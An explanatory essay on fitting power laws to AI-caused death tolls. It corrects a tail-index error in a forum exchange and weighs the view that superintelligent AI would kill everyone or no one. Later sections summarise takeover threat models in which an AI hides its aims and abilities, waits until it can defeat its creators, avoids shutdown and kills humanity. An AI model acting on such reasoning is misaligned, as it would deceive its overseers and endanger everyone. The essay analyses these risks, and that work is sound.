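# Power-law models of AI-caused deaths: what a chance of human extinction implies about the chance of losing 10 percent of humanity

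## How a power law connects extinction to smaller death tolls

A power law is a curve that statisticians use for quantities with no typical size, such as the populations of cities or the death tolls of wars. Small values are common, and larger ones become rarer in a regular way. Deaths in wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws. Nobody can collect data on human extinction, but there are long records of smaller disasters, and a power law links the two with a single number. Writers on catastrophic risk have therefore used power laws to estimate the chance of disasters worse than any on record. Some now apply similar reasoning to AI. For example, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models sudden jumps in AI systems and works out when they lead to heavy-tailed damage, meaning damage in which rare extreme events dominate the total risk.

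The argument about AI deaths usually starts with a probability of extinction and infers the probability of smaller disasters. For example, it might start with a 6 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and infer the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. The 6 percent comes from a November 2024 exchange in the comments under Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. Dickens put the chance that AI causes extinction at 30 percent, and the chance of superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds humans at practically every mental task) within ten years at perhaps 20 percent. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, multiplied the two to get the 6 percent. For comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean of 5 percent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 3 points of which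 came from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent for an AI catastrophe.

### The survival function

The basic tool is the survival function S(x), the probability that at least a fraction x of humanity is killed in a given event or period. S(0.01) is the chance of losing at least 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people today. S(0.1) is the chance of losing at least 10 percent, and S(1) is the chance of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as no living member of the species remaining, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived.

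An event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, so S(0.1) is at least as large as S(1) whatever shape the curve has. Someone who gives extinction a 6 percent chance must therefore give at least a 6 percent chance to losing 10 percent or more of humanity. Any higher figure requires an assumption about the probability of death tolls between 10 percent and 100 percent.

This constraint is easy to overlook because "a disaster that kills 10 percent" can mean either about 10 percent or at least 10 percent. When Grilo asked about the chance of a catastrophe of that size, Dickens answered roughly one in a thousand. Grilo replied that he had meant a loss of 10 percent or more, which cannot be less likely than extinction. The two estimates are consistent if the 0.1 percent covers only losses short of extinction. Adding the 6 percent chance of extinction then gives a 6.1 percent chance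 of losing 10 percent or more. Below, "a 10 percent loss" means a loss of at least 10 percent, including extinction, unless it is described as "short of extinction".

### The power law and its tenfold step

Under a power law the survival function has the form

S(x) = C · x^(−k)

for all x above some minimum size. The constant C sets how common disasters are overall. The exponent k, the tail index, sets how fast they thin out as they get larger. Multiply the size by any factor b and the formula gives S(bx) = b^(−k) · S(x), so the probability always falls by the same factor b^k, wherever on the curve one starts.

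Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, or 0.02 a year. Losses of at least 10 percent occurred a tenth as often, at 0.002 a year, so k is close to 1. If the same power law held up to extinction, extinction would have a rate of 0.0002 a year, though this extrapolates beyond any event in his catalogue.

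Under a power law with k = 1, doubling the share of humanity killed halves the probability, whether the share rises from 1 to 2 percent or from 10 to 20 percent. Most familiar curves lack this property. On an exponential curve where the probability halves with every additional 1 percent killed, going from 1 to 2 percent also halves the probability, but going from 10 to 20 percent divides it by 1,024. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates the power-law property with computer files. If 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. Physicists call such a distribution scale-free because its shape is the same whatever units are used.

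Newman also proves that only a power law has this property. His proof uses the probability density, but it also works for the survival function. Suppose that S(bx) = g(b) · S(x) for every b, where g depends only on b. Differentiating both sides with respect to b and setting b = 1 gives x · S′(x) = g′(1) · S(x), whose only solutions are powers of x. S falls as x grows, so g′(1) is negative and equals −k. Anyone who thinks the probability falls by the same proportion between a 1 percent loss and a 10 percent loss as between 10 percent and everyone, and likewise for every other factor and starting point, is therefore assuming a power law. That assumption leaves no room for something special to happen on the way to extinction.

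The link between extinction and a 10 percent loss now takes one line:

S(1) / S(0.1) = (C · 1^(−k)) / (C · 0.1^(−k)) = 0.1^k = 10^(−k)

This ratio is the conditional extinction chance, the probability that a disaster kills everyone given that it kills at least a tenth of humanity. The constant C cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on how often disasters strike. This is why an index from one field, such as battle deaths, can seem easy to apply to another.

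| Tail index k | Conditional extinction chance, 10^(−k) | 10 percent losses for each extinction, 10^k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.6 percent | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 25.1 percent | 4.0 |
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 |
| 1.6 | 2.5 percent | 39.8 |
| 2 | 1 percent | 100 |

The last column includes extinction among the losses, so at k = 1, nine in ten disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity leave survivors, compared with about two in three at k = 0.5.

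A low index means a heavy tail, so a larger share of the harm comes from the largest events. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, treats k = 1 as the midpoint. At that value, events between one size and its double cause as much total harm, on average, as events between half that size and the size itself, because they are twice as bad but half as frequent. When k is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events, and when k is above 1, smaller events account for more.

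The rule also works in reverse. Take any two probabilities that a person holds, one for a 10 percent loss and one for extinction, and the implied index is the k that would connect them:

implied k = log10 ( P(10 percent loss) / P(extinction) )

Someone who gives a 60 percent chance of losing at least 10 percent of humanity and a 6 percent chance of extinction has an implied index of 1. If the first probability is 12 percent instead, the index is 0.30, and if both are 6 percent, it is zero. Since no probability exceeds 1, a person who gives extinction a 6 percent chance cannot have an implied index above log10(1/0.06), or about 1.22. Some power law fits any two such probabilities, so the implied index is informative only when compared with a measured index or with a third probability from the same person.

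### Two exponents under one name

Papers often report a different exponent from k, and the difference matters a great deal here. Many authors start from the probability density p(x), the probability per unit of size at exactly x, and write the power law as

p(x) = A · x^(−α)

where A is a constant. The survival function adds up the density over everything from x upwards:

S(x) = ∫ₓ^∞ A · u^(−α) du = (A / (α − 1)) · x^(−(α − 1))

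The survival function is also a power law, with exponent k = α − 1. The density is lower by a factor of 10^α for disasters that kill between 10 and 20 percent of humanity than for those that kill between 1 and 2 percent. But the first range is ten times as wide, so the probability of a disaster in that range is lower by a factor of only 10^(α − 1). Newman checked the relation on a million random numbers generated with α = 2.5, and the survival function was a straight line with a slope of 1.5 on logarithmic axes.

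Using α in place of k therefore gives 10^(−α) = 10^(−(k+1)), which is one tenth of the correct answer. An α of 1.6 corresponds to the table's second row, 25.1 percent, but a reader who mistakes it for a tail index would use the fourth row, 2.5 percent. If the calculation starts from a fixed chance of extinction, the same mistake makes the implied frequency of 10 percent losses ten times too high. The error grows with the range of the extrapolation. If the death toll increases by a factor of b, the result is wrong by a factor of b, so a projection from events that kill one person in 10,000 up to extinction would be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

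The density exponent and the tail index are easy to confuse because different papers use α for each. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, use α for the density exponent and note that it typically lies between 2 and 3. Hanson (2007) gives the survival function as P(S > s) = k · s^(−α), so his α is the tail index and his k is only a constant multiplier. For wars, Newman's α is 1.80 and Hanson's is 0.41. Subtracting 1 from Newman's figure converts it to a tail index of 0.80. The two estimates still disagree, but by much less than the printed figures suggest.

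To fit the exponent k of a power law, a statistician first chooses a minimum size, x_min, above which the law seems to hold. In Steinhardt's catalogue it fails below 1 percent, since losses of 0.1 percent occur at a rate of 0.08 a year instead of the 0.2 that the line predicts. The statistician then picks the k that makes the observed events above x_min most probable. This method, called maximum likelihood, gives k = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min) for n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ. The formula sets no upper limit on the size of an event, but deaths cannot exceed the population, so the real curve has to stop at or before x = 1.

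### Probabilities and expected counts

The rule S(1)/S(0.1) = 10^(−k) describes a single event, whereas forecasts like Dickens's cover a period in which several events, or none, could happen. Dividing a 6 percent chance of extinction by a small enough conditional chance of extinction therefore gives a result above 100 percent. Grilo's calculation, with an index of 1.6, gave 239 percent. That figure can't be a probability, but it can be an expected number of events, meaning 2.39 disasters in ten years.

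To convert one into the other, let λ be the expected number of events in the period, and suppose that they strike independently and at a steady rate. Cut the period into n short slices, each with a chance λ/n of an event. The probability that every slice stays quiet is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as the slices get thinner. The probability of at least one event is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

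When λ is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one event. Steinhardt multiplies 0.002 a year by 25 years to get 0.05, and treats this as a 5 percent chance of losing 10 percent of humanity; the exact figure is 4.9 percent. For larger λ they differ more. At λ = 1 the probability is 63 percent, and at λ = 2.39 it is 91 percent.

Published estimates may be given as probabilities or as expected numbers, and the formula can also convert a probability into an expected number. Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) puts the probability of at least one attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 at 11 to 35 percent for the years since 1968. This converts to an expected number of 0.12 to 0.43 attacks.

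The assumption that disasters occur independently is somewhat doubtful. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900, and neither could reject a constant distribution of catastrophes over time. But he notes that the worst epidemics struck populations already weakened by famine. If disasters cluster, the same expected number falls into fewer separate episodes, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

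With that caveat, each value of k gives a definite chance of losing at least 10 percent of humanity. A 6 percent chance of extinction corresponds to an expected number of extinction events of −ln(0.94), or 0.062. Under a power law, the expected number of losses of at least 10 percent is 10^k times as large. For k = 0.5, that is 0.20 losses over the ten years, with an 18 percent chance of at least one. For k = 1, the figures are 0.62 and 46 percent. For k = 2, they are 6.2 and more than 99 percent. The chance falls to 6 percent, the minimum consistent with the assumed chance of extinction, only as k approaches zero.

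## The case that a high chance of extinction requires frequent smaller disasters

Grilo put this argument to Dickens on 20 November 2024, a day after Dickens published *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. In the post, Dickens explained why he had moved towards AI policy and away from causes such as animal welfare, and said that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) was his own most likely cause of death. Grilo asked how likely he thought human extinction was over the next ten years, and how low that probability would have to be before he gave to animal welfare instead. Dickens answered with "off-the-cuff" numbers, the 30 percent for extinction and the 20 percent for superintelligent AI that together yield the 6 percent. He also gave AI a 75 percent chance of causing extinction "if humanity doesn't get its act together". Grilo put the chance of extinction over the decade at below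 one in a million.

Instead of disputing the 30 percent or the 20 percent, Grilo worked out what they would require of smaller disasters. He took a tail index of 1.60, which he described as the mean of the power laws that researchers had fitted to battle deaths per war. With that index, a disaster has a chance of 0.1^1.60, or 2.51 percent, of becoming ten times as large. Grilo then divided the 6 percent chance of extinction by this figure:

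0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39

That is a 239 percent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within ten years, which Grilo called "impossibly high". He suspected that Dickens actually thought a 10 percent loss was about as likely as extinction, whereas a typical power law would make extinction much less likely. Because no probability can exceed 100 percent, an index of 1.60 limits the chance of extinction to 2.51 percent, even if AI were certain to kill at least a tenth of humanity.

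Dickens accepted 6 percent as a fair reading of his rough numbers, but denied that deaths from superintelligent AI would follow a power law. He expected such an AI to kill everyone or no one.

### Why AI disasters might come in all sizes

Grilo's view has more support than his short comment gives. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and rogue systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. Each could kill more or fewer people. An engineered virus might spread across one continent or all of them, and an attack on power grids might last a week or a year. If AI has a sizeable chance of killing everyone in these ways, it would be odd for it to have almost no chance of killing a tenth of humanity in the same ways.

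Research on wars suggests one way a continuous range of sizes can arise. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied annual battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008, and divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. In civil wars, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. A war's size therefore depends partly on a series of random multiplications, and a few large factors in a row can turn a minor conflict into an enormous one. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Without escalation, the paper's model no longer produced wars as large as the real ones.

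If AI disasters grew in steps, as wars do, with a chance of stopping at each step, most would stop well short of extinction. This is only an analogy, and wars themselves vary. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. But the analogy shifts some of the burden of proof to people who expect AI to kill either everyone or no one, because they have to explain why the process would hardly ever stop partway.

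In the model of *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, random fluctuations near a catastrophic threshold can set off sudden jumps with heavy-tailed damage, so even an abrupt change can do harm of widely varying size. The claim that AI would act suddenly is therefore not enough to rebut the case for frequent smaller disasters. The model's result is theoretical and gives no tail index for deaths, so it supports the general shape of Grilo's curve but not any particular number.

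For the same chance of extinction, an exponential curve implies far more disasters that kill 10 percent of humanity than a power law does. Suppose the probability halved with every additional tenth of humanity killed. Going from a 10 percent loss to extinction would take nine halvings, so 10 percent losses would be 512 times as frequent as extinctions. A 6 percent chance of extinction would then imply about 31 such losses in ten years. Grilo suspected that even a power law overestimates extinction, because he thought that the frequency of real disasters falls faster at the highest death tolls, which would make 239 percent too low, if anything.

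### How much the arguments for doom can move the curve

Someone may accept all of this as a starting point and still think AI is a special case. The question is then how much evidence would justify treating it as one. *The curve of AI death*, a post by a user of the discussion site LessWrong, treats the power law as a strong prior, meaning the belief one should hold before looking at the details of a case. It argues that plagues, financial crises and human conflicts all roughly follow this pattern, so deaths from AI probably will too. According to the post, believers in doom seem to expect that a few people will die in self-driving cars and others will lose money to hackers, and that within a few years the toll will jump to more than 8 billion people, all killed in the same second by a nanotechnology attack.

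The user calls such a curve extremely "spikey", almost binary, and argues that its supporters don't have enough information to move so far from the prior. In the user's view, their case consists of thought experiments and loosely defined terms in a field that has not yet settled its basic concepts. Some people who give high estimates are nearly as sceptical of the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent in August 2026, but said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner.

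The post criticizes people who are confident that AI won't cause disasters between small ones and extinction. It doesn't claim that a power law makes AI safe. It notes that power laws can come with large numbers, and that AI might produce a spikier curve than usual because events would move faster.

People can also check forecasts of intermediate death tolls. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, anyone who correctly bets on extinction will not be alive to collect, so the author thinks prices in those markets work more like opinion polls. The post instead offers markets on a range of death tolls. If a forecaster's 6 percent chance of extinction implies frequent smaller disasters, the forecaster should be willing to bet on those too. A forecaster who isn't should revise the 6 percent or explain why the implication fails.

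Such bets would depend on which disasters count as AI disasters. A reader asked the post's author about a laboratory that uses AI to design a pathogen, which then escapes and kills more than 10 million people. The author had no settled rule, but would count the event more fully if AI had contributed more to the pathogen's infectiousness and deadliness, and less fully if human blunders had clearly caused the escape. A forecaster who counts every such case as a pandemic and not as an AI disaster will give a low probability to partial AI disasters. If the same forecaster would blame AI for a pathogen that killed everyone, the probabilities of partial disaster and extinction cover different causes, and the gap between them is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

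### Which exponent the figure of 1.60 is

Everything so far supports the general form of Grilo's argument. But Grilo got the figure of 239 percent by using 1.60 as a tail index, when it is a density exponent.

The number comes from an informal literature review that covers six papers and a book. Their exponents for battle deaths per war range from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. The review writes the power law as P(x) ∝ x^(−α) and adds that a power law with α below 2 has an infinite mean. That remark settles which exponent α is. To find the mean of a distribution, one multiplies each size by its density and adds up the results:

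mean ∝ ∫ x · x^(−α) dx = ∫ x^(1−α) dx

This integral, taken from the minimum size to infinity, is infinite when α is 2 or less. The equivalent threshold for a tail index is 1, so a power law with a tail index of 1.60 has a finite mean. The review's α must be the density exponent, which makes the tail index 1.60 − 1 = 0.60.

The review's wording may have contributed to the confusion. The sentence giving the range was missing its symbol, and a reader's comment suggested filling the gap with "tail index". Grilo later repeated the figure in his exchange with Dickens. He also used it in a separate post on the value of saving lives, where he added 1 to get a density exponent of 2.6. Neither questioned the conversion in their exchange, although Dickens said the exponent's value was uncertain.

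An original fit confirms the lower value. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and fitted a power law to the 51 that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. He reports an α of 1.53, with an uncertainty of 0.07, and a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. These two results make it possible to test both readings of α:

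- A new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century. A little over half of them passed the threshold of 7,061 deaths, which leaves 28 per century.
- The Second World War was about 2,360 times as deadly as a war at the threshold. If the tail index is 0.53, a war above the threshold has a chance of 2,360^(−0.53), or 1.6 percent, of growing that large. That gives 0.46 such wars per century and a 37 percent chance of at least one.
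- If the tail index is 1.53, the chance for each war drops to about 7 in a million, and the chance per century to 0.02 percent.

Clauset's 43 percent is close to the first result, 37 percent, and about 2,000 times the second. The gap between 37 and 43 percent is unsurprising because he averaged over many fits to resampled data, while the calculation above uses a single value. The tail index for his data is therefore about 0.53, close to the corrected mean of 0.60.

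The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's estimates, which the review quotes, imply a similar tail index of about 0.51. He gives any one war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The larger toll is about 240 times the smaller one, but its probability is only 17 times lower. With an index of 1.60, it would be about 6,400 times lower.

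### The calculation with the corrected index

With k = 0.60, the chance that a disaster which kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone is 10^(−0.60), or 25.1 percent. Dickens's 6 percent then gives

0.06 / 0.251 = 0.239

or about 24 percent, exactly a tenth of Grilo's figure. The impossibility disappears. The individual war studies give a range around this value. Their lowest exponent, 1.35, corresponds to a tail index of 0.35 and a 13 percent chance of a 10 percent loss, and their highest, 1.74, to an index of 0.74 and a 33 percent chance.

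Dividing one probability by another also ignores the possibility of several disasters in the same decade. The Poisson formula, which the previous section used to convert expected numbers into probabilities, allows for it. If p is the chance of extinction over the period, the formula becomes

P(10 percent loss) = 1 − (1 − p)^(10^k)

For p = 0.06, this gives a 91 percent chance of losing at least 10 percent of humanity at k = 1.60 and a 22 percent chance at k = 0.60. So even with the wrong exponent, 1.60, Dickens's beliefs would have implied something very hard to believe but not impossible. With the corrected exponent, 0.60, the chance is low enough that a pessimist about AI might well accept it.

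Like Grilo's calculation, *Dark Speculation* (2025) models losses from AI with a Poisson process for the timing of harmful events and a separate probability distribution for the size of each. The paper stresses that users of the model must specify the size distribution, and gives an exponential curve as a simple example. Grilo's calculation instead uses a power law based on wars. His formula doesn't require a steady rate of disasters. It still holds if the danger is low today and rises steeply later in the decade, provided that the mix of large and small disasters stays the same. This condition is a serious limitation for AI, since more capable systems might shift the mix towards the largest disasters.

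### When the numbers contradict each other

Grilo's simple division produces an impossible result whenever the tail index is above log10(1/p), the same limit that applies to the implied index. The limit is 1.22 for a 6 percent chance of extinction and 1.0 for a 10 percent chance. An index of 1.60 is above both limits and an index of 0.60 is well below both, so whether there is a contradiction depends on which index is used.

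With the index k fixed at 0.60, the division gives more than 100 percent only if p exceeds 25.1 percent. Dickens's 6 percent is far below that, but it depends on how likely superintelligent AI is to arrive within ten years. Someone who shares his 30 percent chance of extinction and is at least 84 percent sure of superintelligence within ten years would reach the 25.1 percent threshold. The 30 percent might also be too low for an early arrival, which would leave less time to prepare. If Dickens's 75 percent applied to an early arrival, the chance of extinction within ten years would be 15 percent, and the division would give a 60 percent chance of a 10 percent loss.

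Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that a person's beliefs are incoherent. For Dickens's overall 30 percent, the division gives a 119 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity, but the Poisson formula gives 76 percent. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, according to Scribner. If that means extinction, the division gives more than 100 percent for any index above about 0.00004. But someone who is almost certain of extinction must also be almost certain of losing at least a tenth of humanity, and those beliefs are consistent.

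A more recent estimate shows how much the exponent matters for people at AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His figure suits the calculation unusually well because it is for extinction within a stated period, whereas many estimates of "doom" also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, rounded the figure to 10 percent, but Hubinger gave it as a minimum, so the results calculated from it below are also minimums.

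| Chance of extinction in ten years | Tail index | 10 percent loss, by division | 10 percent loss, by the Poisson formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent (Dickens) | 1.60 | 239 percent | 91 percent |
| 6 percent (Dickens) | 0.60 | 24 percent | 22 percent |
| 10 percent (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.60 | 398 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent (Hubinger's minimum) | 0.60 | 40 percent | 34 percent |

Hubinger would have to expect about four disasters in ten years that each kill at least a tenth of humanity if the wrong exponent is used, while with the right one he would have to put the chance of at least one such disaster at more than one in three. He gave no figure for smaller disasters in that statement and may well reject the power law, so the table shows what he would have to believe if he accepted it.

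### What is left of the argument

Dickens put the chance of smaller disasters at one in a thousand, which still conflicts with the corrected curve. If that figure covers every disaster that kills at least 10 percent of humanity but leaves survivors, his total chance of a 10 percent loss is 6.1 percent, about a quarter of the 24 percent that the power law implies. Under the power law, the chance of such a disaster with survivors is about 18 percent, some 180 times his estimate. His probabilities for extinction and for a 10 percent loss imply an index of 0.007, while even the heaviest-tailed of the war studies has an index of 0.35.

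The correction weakens the objection in *The curve of AI death*. If AI has killed at least a tenth of humanity, Dickens's numbers imply odds of 60 to 1 in favour of it having killed everyone. A tail index of 1.60 gives odds of about 39 to 1 against, so his arguments about superintelligent AI would have to shift the odds by a factor of about 2,300. An index of 0.60 gives odds of only 3 to 1 against, which reduces the factor to about 180. That is still a large shift to base on thought experiments, but a prior taken from wars already gives about a one in four chance that a disaster this large kills everyone.

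Dickens could resolve the conflict in three ways. He could keep his 6 percent chance of extinction and accept a chance of about 24 percent that at least a tenth of humanity dies. He could keep his 6.1 percent chance of a 10 percent loss and lower his chance of extinction to a quarter of that, about 1.5 percent. Or he could keep both numbers and deny that deaths from superintelligent AI follow a power law, which is the position he took.

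## The case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone or no one

Dickens told Grilo that he liked the calculation as a way of thinking, but he rejected its result. In the comments under *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he said his "plurality model", the one he believed more than any other single model, was that superintelligent AI "either kills 100% of people or it kills no people". He thought a power law might describe battle deaths, and that it often gives a decent fit to mixtures of varied events, such as mass deaths from all causes combined. He gave it little weight for superintelligent AI, which he saw as a different sort of case.

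He allowed for disasters short of extinction. For example, a country might give an autonomous AI control of its nuclear arsenal, and the AI might bomb several cities. But he thought such events were much less likely than a superintelligent AI deciding to kill everyone, which is why his estimate was only one in a thousand. Including extinction, his chance of losing at least 10 percent of humanity is 6.1 percent, which implies an index of 0.007.

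No ordinary heavy tail has an index that low. A power law through Dickens's two probabilities would give a 6.4 percent chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people, and only a 7.1 percent chance of one that kills anyone, although self-driving cars have already killed people. A lump of probability on extinction describes his beliefs far better than any power law does. A distribution is all-or-nothing if, like his, it puts nearly all the probability on no deaths or on the death of everyone.

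Dickens also argued that someone could be 99 percent confident in a power law and still get most of their estimated chance of human extinction from other models. If the remaining 1 percent of confidence goes to a model in which extinction has a 6 percent chance, that model contributes 0.06 percent to the estimate. This is 600 times the one-in-a-million ceiling Grilo gave for the decade.

The same reasoning raises doubts about Dickens's one in a thousand, because a plurality can be well under half. If he gives the all-or-nothing model 40 percent of his confidence, the average chance of a 10 percent loss with survivors across his other models must be at most 0.17 percent, or his total would be above one in a thousand. He didn't say what those models were, so it is hard to judge whether their average could be that low.

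### Why an AI would wait, and why it would not stop

Dickens gave no mechanism in his reply. The fullest account comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI with growing abilities and goals that leave out human welfare.

A failed attack would expose such an AI, and people could then shut it down. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that killing everyone becomes a real option only once the AI fully expects to defeat its creators. Until then, it does better to wait and grow stronger, and it can hide its aims and abilities. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky similarly expects a superintelligent AI to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

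Once the AI has won, its use of resources could kill everyone. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *But why would the AI kill us?* he responds to the objection that the sun holds far more energy than living things do. He replies that an indifferent AI could harvest both, and that consuming the sun would kill everyone anyway. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) includes another reason in its reconstruction of the case for extinction. People would probably resist an AI that was dismantling their environment, even if they could survive the changes, so it might kill them first. These reasons would still apply after a tenth of humanity had died, because the survivors would still use resources and could still resist.

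Yudkowsky's best-known scenario also rules out a partial toll, because everyone dies within the same second and nothing could stop the killing at 10 percent. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. *The curve of AI death* finds this nanotechnology attack very implausible, while Yudkowsky describes it as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do.

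Another of his reasons for expecting few outcomes in between concerns an AI's goals rather than its tactics. In *AGI Ruin* he says that nearly all the difficulty of alignment is in building a powerful AI that is less than certain to kill everyone, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the chance below 5 percent with slightly more effort. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. On this view, hardly any AI would have goals that led it to kill a tenth of humanity and spare the rest.

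Yudkowsky applied this view to death tolls in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a market on whether AI will kill that many people in less than three months. He wrote, "Most cases where this happens are cases where AI kills everyone." He thought it was a narrower case, and not very likely, that half a billion people would die and Manifold would still be able to pay traders.

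His word "most" sets an upper limit on his implied index. Under a power law with index k, a disaster that kills at least 5 percent of humanity has a 0.05^k chance of killing everyone. That chance is more than half only if k is below 0.23. The corrected war index of 0.60 gives a 17 percent chance, and even the lowest index from the war studies, 0.35, gives 35 percent.

In the same comment, Yudkowsky said that the narrower case would most likely be a pandemic that somebody built with the help of an AI that was not superintelligent. He and Soares draw this distinction again in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, and that a superintelligent one doesn't make clumsy mistakes that give people a last chance to shut it down. But a weaker AI might help a terrorist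 make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) also predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone and treats AI-assisted pandemics as a real possibility.

The all-or-nothing claim therefore covers only superintelligent AI. Dickens's figure of one in a thousand also depends on the assumption that weaker systems will hardly ever kill 10 percent of humanity or more. A loss that large would take an extraordinary pandemic. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at 15 to 35 million, and losing 10 percent of humanity would mean at least 23 times as many deaths.

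### Why a single contest breaks the power law

Dickens remarked that power laws typically come from combinations of exponentials. One such combination shows what his view changes. Suppose that a disaster's death toll starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at a rate g, and that at every moment something may stop it, at a constant rate s. The chance that it is still growing after a time t is e^(−st). The toll reaches x when t = ln(x/x₀)/g, so

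S(x) = S(x₀) · e^(−s · ln(x/x₀)/g) = S(x₀) · (x/x₀)^(−s/g)

This is a power law with tail index k = s/g. The index is higher when disasters stop more readily or grow more slowly. Whatever the current toll, the chance that the disaster stops before the toll grows tenfold is 1 − 10^(−k). That chance is 75 percent for an index of 0.60 and 1.6 percent for Dickens's index of 0.007.

A war can stop at any size because one side runs out of soldiers or both agree to a truce. An epidemic can stop because of a quarantine or because too few people are left to infect. If the chance of stopping, relative to the speed of growth, is about the same at every size, the curve is scale-free. On the all-or-nothing view, nearly all stopping happens before anyone dies, because developers discover the AI's plans or turn out to have given it harmless goals. Once the AI strikes from a winning position, s drops almost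 to zero. A single ratio s/g then no longer describes the whole process, and the probability is concentrated on either no deaths or human extinction.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) lists possible benchmarks for AI risk, including a power law for bioterrorism and biowarfare extended to 8 billion deaths. It also includes the objection that artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle most intellectual work) would act as an agent and so would probably do more damage than an accident. But generals and terrorists are also agents, and their attacks vary widely in size, so the objection works only if nobody can stop the AI.

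After Yudkowsky's comment on Manifold, another user asked him which parameter could have a threshold at which AI suddenly goes from killing no one to killing everyone. The natural candidate is the AI's chance of winning an open conflict. In epidemic models, a modest change in one parameter can split a distribution in two. *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak* simulated outbreaks in which each early case infected an average of either 1.2 or 1.8 other people. At 1.2, final sizes ranged from 0 to 73 percent of the population, and small and large outbreaks were only weakly separated. At 1.8, they ranged from 0 to 91 percent, with a clear gap between small and large outbreaks. *Contact-Based Model for Epidemic Spreading on Temporal Networks* found a similar change from one peak to two as the probability of infection rose.

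Real epidemics fit this pattern less neatly. *A novel geo-hierarchical population mobility model for spatial spreading of resurgent epidemics* describes large ones as coming in repeated waves and staying limited in overall size, and fits power laws to parts of their distributions. Barriers between communities may explain some of the difference. In *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics*, a model of the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, outbreaks stayed small where people mixed in small communities. Where communities were larger, an outbreak that began to spread became increasingly certain to grow very large. An all-or-nothing outcome from AI would similarly require that AI could reach every country, island and bunker. That is more demanding than anything in the epidemic simulations, where even the largest outbreak left 9 percent of the population uninfected.

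A dam failure is a simpler threshold process. Rising water does no harm downstream until the dam gives way, and then much of the reservoir escapes at once. But reservoirs vary widely in size, so the death tolls can too, even though each failure is sudden. A threshold gives an all-or-nothing distribution only if every crossing does about the same amount of harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think that would be true of superintelligent AI. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the book's supplement, they say that it would most likely consume the Earth for resources.

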